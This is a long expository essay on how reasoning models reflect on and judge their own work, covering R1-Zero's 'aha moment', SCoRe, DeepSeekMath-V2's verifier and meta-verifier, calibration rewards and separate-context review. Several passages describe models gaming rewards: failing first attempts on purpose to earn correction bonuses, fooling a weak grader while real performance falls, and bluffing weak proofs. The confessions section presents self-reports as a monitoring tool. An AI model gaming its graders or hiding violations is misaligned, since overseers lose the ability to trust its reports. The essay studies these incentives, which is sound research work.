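Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. Guo and colleagues counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was rare early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

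Guo and colleagues called this change an "aha moment". In their example, an intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. They took this as a sign that a model with the right incentives can learn to rethink its approach without anyone teaching it how.

The evidence is weaker than the phrase suggests. The printed excerpt ends shortly after the restart, when the model has only repeated its first squaring step, so it shows the model starting over but not finding an error. The word list includes "but" and "however", which appear in almost any long argument. Responses also grew about as fast as the word counts. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 maths questions to the base model and R1-Zero and found that correct responses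 averaged 621 and 4,965 characters respectively, an eightfold increase. The length and word-count measurements used different questions, but they suggest that reflective words may have been no more frequent relative to length at the end of training than at the beginning.

A longer output limit may also explain the timing of "wait". At step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum output length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped at that point.

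### Examples again in DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the model it released as a product, DeepSeek went back to training on examples. Guo and colleagues sampled traces from R1-Zero, kept those with right answers and readable formatting, and had people and a language model rewrite them in a conversational first person. They preferred traces that included reflection and verification, so R1's habit of reflecting is partly the result of selection and editing. Guo and colleagues write that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects heuristics that DeepSeek engineered, and that users may trust the reasoning more than they should.

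The developers fine-tuned the base model on these few thousand examples, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, they fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 reasoning traces with correct answers. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

After the first fine-tuning, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, 19 points below R1-Zero. It had learned the style of a good reasoner from a small set of examples chosen for reflection, but only part of the accuracy. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the size of the set. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%.

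Training on larger sets of examples works better. The developers also fine-tuned smaller models on the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, or weights, reached 72.6% on AIME this way, while one of the same size that had only reinforcement learning reached 47.0%. Imitation can evidently work very well if there are enough traces and they come from a strong reasoner. This makes the general idea behind Reflection 70B look more plausible than its launch did. But models learn much besides reflection from traces, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reflection.

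### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Guo and colleagues wrote that reflection and self-verification "appeared to emerge organically" during reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (April 2025), the company Essential AI looked for them earlier, in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The developers of OLMo-2, a family of open models, had published snapshots saved during training, and Essential AI tested 40 of them on six tasks covering mathematics, code, logic and trivia.

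Each prompt contained a question and a chain of thought with a planted error that led to a wrong answer. The researchers added "Wait," and let the model continue. In a harder version, the faulty reasoning was the model's own and came from questions that every snapshot of that model size had answered incorrectly.

The models recovered at least once from planted errors in 231 of the 240 combinations of snapshot and task, and from their own errors in 154. A single recovery is weak evidence, and Essential AI counted any right answer after a planted error as reflection, even if the model never mentioned the error. The more informative result is that accuracy on the planted errors rose with the amount of pre-training, with an average correlation of 0.76. Some outputs openly acknowledged a mistake, as when an early snapshot with 7 billion parameters wrote, "Wait, we forgot the cow!", and such outputs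 accounted for most of the improvement on maths problems.

Models learned to acknowledge their own errors sooner than they learned to fix them. On GSM8K, pre-training compute had a correlation of 0.75 with the rate of explicit acknowledgement, but only 0.26 with accuracy. The questions were deliberately difficult, and there were only 68 for the largest models.

To find out what "Wait," does, the researchers compared it with two other endings on a revised version of GSM8K. One added nothing and the other added "Wait, I made a mistake". With nothing added, the models still recovered from some errors, and did so more often as pre-training went on. Accuracy with "Wait," alone closely followed a weighted average,

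accuracy = e × B + (1 − e) × A,

where e is the share of outputs that openly acknowledge an error, B is the accuracy when the prompt admits the mistake outright, and A is the accuracy with nothing added, counting only right answers that don't mention an error. So "Wait," seems to help because it sometimes gets the model to acknowledge the error, and it did this more often in snapshots with more pre-training.

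The experiment shows that a base model can reflect when someone else supplies the "Wait,", but R1-Zero has to write the word itself. Liu and colleagues had already looked for this habit in base models in a pilot study of February 2025, *There May not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They sampled 40,000 responses to 500 maths questions from each of several base models and searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". They left out "wait" because it often doesn't signal reflection. Every model family except Llama used such phrases without further training.

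In their March paper, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model of R1-Zero, which the pilot study had not included. It too showed a fair amount of reflection. One of its solutions contains the stage direction "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking."

The claim that reinforcement learning creates reflection is therefore wrong for the model that made the claim famous. Guo and colleagues say that the base model was trained on a great deal of reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Their best evidence for the claim is an experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning it scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. There were no traces from reasoning models for it to learn from, so the gain must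 have another source. But AIME scores don't measure reflection, and the model could have learned to reflect from ordinary text, since people also write "no, that's wrong" in forum posts and worked solutions.

Much of the reflection in base models was useless. In the pilot study, reflection sometimes confirmed a right answer, sometimes corrected a wrong one, sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one, and sometimes repeated itself without producing an answer. Liu and colleagues call reflection that does not improve the solution "superficial self-reflection". In one small Qwen model, most of the reflective phrases appeared in responses that ended in a wrong answer. That alone doesn't prove that reflection did harm, because hard questions lead to both more reflection and more errors.

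### What reinforcement learning adds

Even when the base model already reflects, reinforcement learning can change how often and how well it does so. Researchers disagree about whether this training enables a model to solve new problems or mainly makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. For reflection, the evidence so far fits the second view better.

In a small run from the pilot study, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had to combine three or four numbers to hit a target. It earned 0 for an unreadable answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a right answer. For the first 88 steps, the model mainly learned to earn the 0.1 for correct formatting. Long, wrong responses became rarer, and the average length fell. The model then began to earn the full reward by trying more combinations, and the length rose again. This sudden rise follows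 from a reward with an easy part and a hard part, though other researchers had taken it as the aha moment. Liu and colleagues conclude that training turns superficial reflection into effective reflection and produces more superficial reflection as a side effect. The task suits retrying unusually well, because the model can check each attempt with simple arithmetic.

Some of the growth in length may have nothing to do with reasoning. GRPO usually divides each output's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 5,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a 500-token one, so training drifts towards long wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy held up. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not show the division by length, so it is unclear how much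 this bias affected R1-Zero.

R1-Zero reflects more than its base model, but the extra reflection doesn't reliably accompany better answers. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. Differences in question difficulty can't explain this result, because the comparison is between responses to the same question. But a model may reflect more in attempts that are already going badly, which would make reflection look less helpful than it is.

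d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed the process through training. They used GRPO to train Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4o look for places where a trace abandons one strategy for another. This is a narrower target than reflection, since a simple recheck doesn't count. Such shifts appeared in 6.3% of more than a million traces and did not become more common as training went on.

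In the paper's main comparison, its smallest model was correct in 2.6% of traces with a shift and 16.4% of traces without one. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because most of the shifts came from a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved. On maths problems, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without, and the gap shrank to about eight points when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem.

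Telling the same model to reconsider and try again raised its maths accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. By the paper's counts, the second attempt fixed about 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of the right ones, so c and d in the accuracy balance were almost equal. Accuracy rose only because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The same rates would lower the accuracy of a model that started with more right answers than wrong ones.

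These models are weak, and the training hardly improved them. The smallest went from 31% to 35% on maths. Guo and colleagues report that their early attempts with small models also failed. Responses got longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate, and large gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. Results from small models are therefore a poor guide to how reinforcement learning affects reflection in large ones.

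Larger models can have this problem too. In March 2026, Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, described what it calls "Oops moments" while training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters from its base version. The model works out the right answer, then reflects unnecessarily and changes it to a wrong one. A reward based on the final answer then penalises the whole output, including the sound reasoning before the reflection.

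DeepSeek no longer relies only on final-answer rewards to produce reflection. It also trained its 2026 V4 models as graders, rewarding them separately for judging answers well.

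## Rewarding the self-evaluation separately from the answer

Rewarding the final answer makes checking more common where it helps on average, but a careful check and an empty one receive the same reward if both outputs end in the same answer. Developers have therefore tried rewarding the evaluation itself. This requires a program to locate the evaluation, so most of this work uses marked reflection or a further model call instead of mixed reflection.

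### One reward for every token

GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, gives every token in an output the same advantage, so it cannot reward a useful self-check more than the rest of the output. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a key limitation of GRPO. Deciding which parts of an output deserve the reward is called credit assignment.

The signal disappears when every output in a group gets the same reward, because each reward then equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. A model therefore learns nothing about checking from problems it always solves or about admitting failure from problems it never solves.

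One remedy is to give different tokens different amounts of credit. Yang and colleagues have the model score its own output twice, once from the question alone and once with privileged information such as a verified solution. The correctness of the answer still determines whether training makes the output more or less probable, but the difference between the two scores determines how strongly training adjusts each token. When they instead trained the model to imitate its better-informed copy directly, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined, and the model began to cite a "reference solution" that it could not see. The revised method avoids these problems, and it beat the base model by an average of 4.69% on five tests of reasoning about images and text. However, it measures how well a token fits a known solution rather than whether a check was sound, and a reference solution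 without mistakes gives little guidance on how to catch them.

The other remedy is to give the evaluation a reward of its own.

### SCoRe and the second attempt

An early version of this approach rewarded the change between a model's two answers to the same problem. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models to attempt each problem twice. After the first attempt, whether it was right or wrong, the model receives the same instruction to correct any error there might be in its solution. The first solution and its working stay in the context, so this is not separate-context review. The model also writes no critique, because it is instructed only to give a new solution. The training program can therefore compare the two answers, but it cannot score the model's judgment of the first one, because the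 model never states it.

Without training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. Kumar and colleagues first tried to fix this by fine-tuning the model on examples it had generated. In the table, "fixed" and "spoiled" are percentages of all problems.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed | Spoiled |
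|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Examples of successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same pairs plus right answers left alone | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

A model that trained only on successful corrections changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. When the training pairs also included right answers left unchanged, the model stopped changing anything. As training on the pairs went on, the model got better at correcting the original model's first attempts but worse at correcting its own, because the examples came from an earlier version of the model that made different mistakes.

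Reinforcement learning avoids that mismatch because the model trains on its current mistakes. But simply rewarding the second answer also failed. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not, and the model soon learned to repeat its first answer in most cases. The accuracy balance shows why this can happen. Training can raise the final accuracy by raising a, the first-answer accuracy, while c and d both shrink to zero. On the training problems, answering correctly the first time and keeping that answer earns the same reward as learning to correct a wrong one, and is apparently easier to learn.

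SCoRe counters this in two stages. Stage I rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the base model. With the first attempt held in place, the model can earn more only by improving the second. Stage II then rewards both attempts, but changes the reward for the second from r₂ to

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), with α = 10,

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fixing a wrong answer now earns 11, keeping a right answer earns 1, leaving a wrong answer wrong earns 0, and spoiling a right answer earns −10.

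SCoRe credits each attempt only with its own immediate reward, so the tokens of the first attempt earn r₁ and gain nothing from a later correction. Otherwise, a model could benefit from failing the first attempt on purpose, because the repair would earn 11, whereas two right answers would earn only 2 in total.

After this training, the second attempt raised accuracy on MATH by 4.4 points instead of lowering it by 11.2. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. So on mathematics SCoRe mostly taught the model when to leave an answer alone, and the model still fixed only 14.5% of its wrong answers. On the coding test HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro improved mostly by fixing more wrong answers. The share of problems it fixed rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share it changed from right to wrong fell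 only from 4.9% to 3.0%.

Both stages contributed to the gain between attempts on MATH, which fell to 2.2 points without Stage I and 2.6 without the bonus. The more demanding comparison is with a model trained in the ordinary way to answer once, which scored 61.8%. SCoRe's second attempt scored 2.6 points higher but required the model to write two solutions. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of correction, and further rounds added little.

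### A verifier for proofs, and a check on the verifier

SCoRe needs a final answer that a program can check against the correct one. Mathematical proofs often have no such answer, and even when they do, a model can reach it by bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and then rated them valid. When the researchers asked a model to write and evaluate a proof in one output, it tended to rate the proof correct even when an external verifier easily found flaws. In November 2025 they published a model trained to evaluate its proofs more accurately.

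They began with the outside verifier. From the website Art of Problem Solving they collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, and had an existing DeepSeek model write solutions. Mathematicians then graded a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and ends with a score s′. If the mathematicians gave the proof a score of s, the verifier earns

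R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

provided its response has the required format.

A verifier can earn this reward in full with a wrong explanation, as long as its score is right. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it divides by zero in its fourth line. A verifier that misses this error but gives the proof 0 for a nonexistent gap in the ninth line still gets the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, a model that reviews the verifier's analysis. Mathematicians had graded a set of such analyses, again on the scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their grades. Its instructions are to check whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. If every reported fault is imaginary, the analysis gets 0. If only some are, it gets 0.5. The verifier's full reward then became

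R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta.

Because the reward terms are multiplied, a correct score no longer earns any reward if all the faults cited for it are invented. Meta-verification raised the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs, as graded by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

The meta-verifier checks whether the faults reported in an analysis are real, but not whether the analysis missed any. According to its prompt, an analysis that finds nothing wrong counts as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only R_score penalises missed faults.

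### A proof followed by a self-analysis

The verifier was also used to train the proof generator. The generator writes a proof under the heading "Solution" and then analyses it under the heading "Self Evaluation", using the same three scores as the verifier. This is a clear example of marked reflection, but mixed reflection remains, since the prompt also tells the model to find and fix faults before it finalises the proof. The prompt's advice on honesty ends with a threat: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

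The verifier gives the proof a score R_Y = s, and this number also serves as the standard for the generator's own score s′. The reward is

R = R_format · (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), with R_Z = R_score · R_meta.

R_format is 1 if the output has the right form and 0 otherwise. When R_format and R_meta are both 1, the possible rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator scores itself 0 | Generator scores itself 0.5 | Generator scores itself 1 |
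|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

A wrong proof gets a reward of 0 if the model rates it perfect and 0.24 if the model correctly rates it 0. A correct proof gets 0.88 if the model underrates it at 0.5 and 1 if the model rates it perfect.

If the self-analysis counted for too much, a model might do best by writing a hopeless proof and confidently calling it hopeless. With weights of 0.76 for the proof and 0.24 for the self-analysis, the lowest reward in each row is higher than the highest reward in the row above, so a better proof always gets a higher reward, however badly the model judges it. Raising the proof's score by half a point adds 0.38, which is more than the 0.24 a bad self-analysis can lose. For any weights that add up to 1, this holds as long as the self-analysis counts for less than a third.

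An output that fails but acknowledges the failure still gets a meaningful reward. Suppose all 16 proofs in a group are wrong, and four outputs state this while twelve state that the proof is perfect. If only the proof were rewarded, all 16 advantages would be zero. With the self-analysis included, standard GRPO gives the four honest outputs an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. A group with four right answers and twelve wrong ones would get the same values, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the small weight on the self-analysis. Problems that are too hard for the model can therefore be used to train it to acknowledge failure.

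The reward is less suited to expressing doubt, because it favours the most likely verdict over a truthful statement of confidence. Suppose the model assigns a proof a 60% chance of deserving 1 and a 40% chance of deserving 0. Its expected R_score is 0.6 if it answers 1, 0.5 if it answers 0.5 and 0.4 if it answers 0, so it does best by claiming the proof is perfect. The meta-verifier slightly strengthens this incentive because it only examines reported faults.

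Although the reward scores the proof and the self-analysis separately, it combines the scores into a single number for the whole output. GRPO then gives both parts the same advantage, so rewarding an honest account of a wrong proof also makes the tokens of that proof more probable.

A more basic limit is that the reward compares the generator's self-score with the verifier's score, which can be wrong. If the verifier misses a flaw and gives the proof 1, a generator that points out the flaw and scores its proof 0.5 earns a reward of 0.88 instead of 1. Shao and colleagues tried to keep the verifier ahead of the generator by retraining it on new proofs that were hard to judge. To label each proof, they ran many independent verifications and used the meta-verifier to check the faults they reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof got that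 score. If it confirmed no faults in any analysis, the proof got 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with the experts' judgments.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Those results also depended on extensive search at answer time, so the model's work on the problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad is better evidence of self-evaluation. It wrote 32 proofs for each problem and graded them itself, and the proofs it rated highest were much better than the average. When it failed to solve a competition problem, it usually identified real faults in its proofs.

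We don't know how much of this comes from the 0.24 weight on the self-evaluation reward, because the paper doesn't include a comparison with a generator trained on R_Y alone. Such a generator would also have started from a trained verifier, so it might have judged its own proofs fairly well without being rewarded for it.

### Solving and judging are different skills

In a more controlled test, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Both versions were trained for 1,000 steps on the same mathematics problems, but one was rewarded for right answers and the other only for correctly judging its own answers.

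In the second version, the model solves a batch of problems, and a program labels each answer right or wrong. The model then gets a new prompt with a problem and one of its answers, and has to classify the answer as right or wrong. In the paper's notation, this prompt leaves out the reasoning trace, so the setup corresponds to separate-context review. The researchers dropped problems on which every answer was wrong and kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that the model couldn't get a high reward by always giving the same label.

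The table shows average accuracy and length on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts on solutions written by another model, a small one that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs.

| Model and reward | Problems solved (%) | Tokens per solution | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, right answers | 20.2 | 1,604 | 45.95 |
| 1.5 billion, correct verdicts | 21.7 | 1,227 | 62.31 |
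| 3 billion, right answers | 28.5 | 3,273 | 55.19 |
| 3 billion, correct verdicts | 29.5 | 1,936 | 65.69 |
| 7 billion, right answers | 38.9 | 4,458 | 68.84 |
| 7 billion, correct verdicts | 38.4 | 1,152 | 69.50 |

Training on answers changed the accuracy of the verdicts by +0.37, −4.63 and +4.38 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Training on verdicts improved it by 16.73, 5.87 and 5.04 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to judge solutions, but learning to judge solutions helps it solve problems. The first claim is convincing for the two smaller models. For the largest, training on answers improved judgement almost as much as training on verdicts, so the asymmetry may fade as models grow.

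More surprisingly, the verdict-trained models solved about as many problems on average as the answer-trained ones, even though they were never rewarded for solving any, and the largest used roughly a quarter as many tokens. On AIME 2025, however, the verdict-trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7%, compared with 18.1% for the answer-trained one. The improvement over the untrained models was also modest, at least for the smallest model. With a vote over 32 answers, training on verdicts raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 52.2% to 55.2%, and training on answers raised it to 54.2%.

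Chen and colleagues think that a model with better judgement notices when its reasoning has gone wrong and so wastes less text on empty checks. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue them. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on verdicts recovered much more often than the untrained one, whereas training on answers helped only slightly. This suggests that practising verdicts in a separate context can improve mixed reflection.

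The gains in solving may also have a simpler explanation. To judge whether 156 is the right number of pens, a model more or less has to work out that the answer is 166. Practice in judging is therefore also practice in solving, and the reward still comes from the answer key. This would explain the higher accuracy, but not the better recovery from inserted mistakes.

Combining the two rewards worked best when Chen and colleagues alternated between phases of training on solving and on judging. This raised the three models' average accuracy to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, which is 0.9 to 2.5 points above training on answers alone. Mixing both tasks into every training step helped the smallest model a little, made no difference to the middle one and lowered the largest to 37.2%. They tested only small models from one family, and only on mathematics. DeepSeekMath-V2 combines the two rewards in every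 step and evidently did well, so the advantage of alternating may not carry over to large models or to proofs.

A test of a different kind of judgement also found that accuracy can improve without judgement improving. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, had a model answer a question, showed it a challenger's answer and argument, and asked for a verdict on the challenge and a final answer. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma-2 9B only 25.1%. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, they ended on the right answer 84.1% and 93.2% of the time. This suggests that the models often gave in to challenges without weighing the arguments. Training for accuracy improved the first answers but hardly changed how often the models gave up right ones. The same was true of SCoRe, which Abbasloo and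 Cheng retrained for comparison. A model that has learned not to spoil its right answers when rechecking them can evidently still abandon them when someone argues against them.

Their own method rewards the model for correctly judging a challenge to its answer. The model answers, argues against its answer in a separate context, then returns to its original role to rule on the argument and answer again. A correct first answer earns 1, a correct second answer normally earns 1, and a correct ruling on the opposing answer earns 0.4. The model loses 0.5 if it gives up a correct answer or rejects a valid correction. Without the penalty for rejecting valid corrections, it could learn never to change its answer. The arguments against its answer earn no reward, so the model has no incentive to make them weak.

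After this training, the models gave up right answers less often than the conventionally trained versions, by an average of 25.3 percentage points for Qwen and 36.1 for Gemma, and their first answers were no less accurate. Because the training rewarded both the ruling and the final answer, the improvement doesn't show how much the 0.4 contributed on its own. But training on accuracy alone did not produce the improvement, so some reward for the ruling seems necessary.

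### Confidence as a number

A verdict of right or wrong leaves no room for doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a probability instead. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and then gives a confidence q between 0 and 1. Each part has its own tags, so the analysis is marked reflection. With k = 1 for a right answer and k = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

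R = k − (q − k)².

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of probability forecasts. At full confidence, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1. At a confidence of 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

Unlike the absolute difference in DeepSeekMath-V2, this formula rewards a truthful statement of doubt. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

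p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

This is largest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so in theory reporting its confidence honestly does not make it less accurate.

Not every scoring rule has that property. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if the model reports 50% confidence. The model would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong and report zero confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded rule, which limits how large the penalty can get, avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

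They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA questions, sometimes after removing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. Accuracy was 63.0% with ordinary training for correctness and 62.1% with the new reward. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 with ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward. On mathematics, the new reward gave a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training, and accuracy was again almost the same.

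A model can have a low calibration error without being able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time could reach an error of zero by always stating 62% confidence. Another measure is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On HotpotQA, the trained model scored 0.69 and the ordinary one 0.50. The trained model still gave many wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

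Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from that of the written analysis. When they told the trained model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its outputs shrank from 249 tokens to 113. When they asked the ordinarily trained model to write the analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the benefit came from training on the reward rather than from writing the analysis at test time. But the model had written analyses throughout its training, and these may have helped it learn.

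On six other datasets, calibration error was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward. The untrained model's error was 0.40, so ordinary training made the model more overconfident. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the new model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same scoring rule and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. It aims to improve calibration with little loss of accuracy.

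### Confessions

Besides errors in its answer, a model might report that it ignored an instruction or exploited a weakness in the grading. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to do this. After the model has answered, a further message prompts it for a confession. The model then lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

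In one example, a user wants a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes the letter and puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts are wrong. The first sentence, for instance, has 11 words. In its confession, the model reports that it failed to meet the requirement.

A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. Its score applies only to the text of the confession and never affects the reward for the answer. DeepSeekMath-V2 instead adds its two rewards together. OpenAI's researchers compare the confession to an "anonymous tip line" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model can earn a reward for reporting its own misbehavior and still keep any reward the misbehavior earned.

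Rewarding the confession separately from the answer removes the incentive to hide misconduct, but it doesn't discourage the misconduct itself. If cheating on the main task earns a higher reward, training continues to reinforce it. OpenAI acknowledges this and presents confessions as a monitoring tool that reveals bad behaviour but doesn't prevent it.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it is hard to interpret without the rate of misbehaviour in each test. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

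A more informative experiment used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The main model learned to fool the grader with its answers, so its apparent performance rose while its real performance fell. Meanwhile, its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a convincing lie. This is plausible when the model has accurate information about what it did, but it assumes that honesty is easier to learn, and lying might be easier for a more capable model. OpenAI trained the method only on a small scale and calls it a proof of concept.

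Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. Honesty training can't do much about unnoticed mistakes. A model that believes 17 × 12 is 194 would honestly report that it followed every instruction.

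## Reviewing an answer in a separate context

Separate-context review is meant to catch mistakes that a model missed in its own work. It is the strongest form of separation because the new call receives the answer but not the thinking behind it.

Separate review is more useful for proofs, programs and documents, where checking the work is different from doing it again, than for bare answers. A reviewer can follow a proof line by line without the thinking trace, but it can check a bare answer such as "156 pens" only by solving the problem again and comparing the results. Suppose that the first call and the reviewer are each right 90% of the time on such problems and that their errors are independent. Of 1,000 first answers, 100 are wrong, and the reviewer disputes at least 90 of them. It also gets 90 of the 900 correctly answered problems wrong, and disputes those answers too. Its objections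 are therefore right only about half the time, and replacing every disputed answer with the reviewer's would leave accuracy at 90%.

### Why a model might overlook its own errors

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that writes and checks mathematical proofs. They had noticed that when they separated a solution from the thinking tokens and gave the model better prompts, it could recognise flaws it had missed while writing the solution. They suggest two explanations but tested neither.

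One problem with reviewing an answer in the same context is that a long thinking trace can mislead the model by supporting a wrong answer. A language model's estimate of a statement's probability depends on all the text before it. For a wrong answer y₀, the probability π(y₀ | x, z) can be close to 1 once the trace z contains arguments for it, even if π(y₀ | x) is small. A trace that contains "17 × 12 = 194" twice makes both a third 194 and a favourable verdict more likely. Deleting the trace removes this influence.

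The other explanation is that training rewards bluffing. If only correct final answers earn a reward, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while an honest "I could not solve this" earns nothing. A model trained this way may learn to present weak solutions confidently, which would fit the finding in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that proof generators overrate their own proofs. A reviewing call doesn't have to produce a solution, so the habit may not carry over to it. If so, switching the model from solving to reviewing could help even if the original trace stayed in its context.

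Models may also treat text differently when it appears to be their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compared a model's ratings of an output with no stated author to its ratings when the output was attributed to itself or to another model. In one test, models wrote short stories about moral dilemmas from Reddit and then rated how harmful the stories were. Ratings tended to shift most when a model rated its own story. Other models' outputs did not get the same boost, so naming an author is not enough to explain the effect.

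Length is a more ordinary possible explanation. *Cross-Context Review* notes that a working session can exceed 50,000 tokens, while a fresh reviewer may need to read only about 5,000, and models tend to use long inputs less reliably.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy: deleting the trace, changing the role, relabelling the text or shortening the input. A new call does all four at once, which makes it attractive in practice, but it's unclear which change is responsible for any improvement.

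### The same error from the user and from the model

*Self-Correction Bench* comes closest to testing the effect of attribution alone. It places an identical error either in the model's turn, as if the model had just written it, or in the user's message. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the given answer is 3. The model stopped there when the 3 was in its own turn, but replied that the answer was 2 when the 3 was in the user's message. The faulty reasoning stays visible in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of deleting a reasoning trace.

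The measure is called the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − P(right final answer | error in the model's turn) / P(right final answer | error in the user's message).

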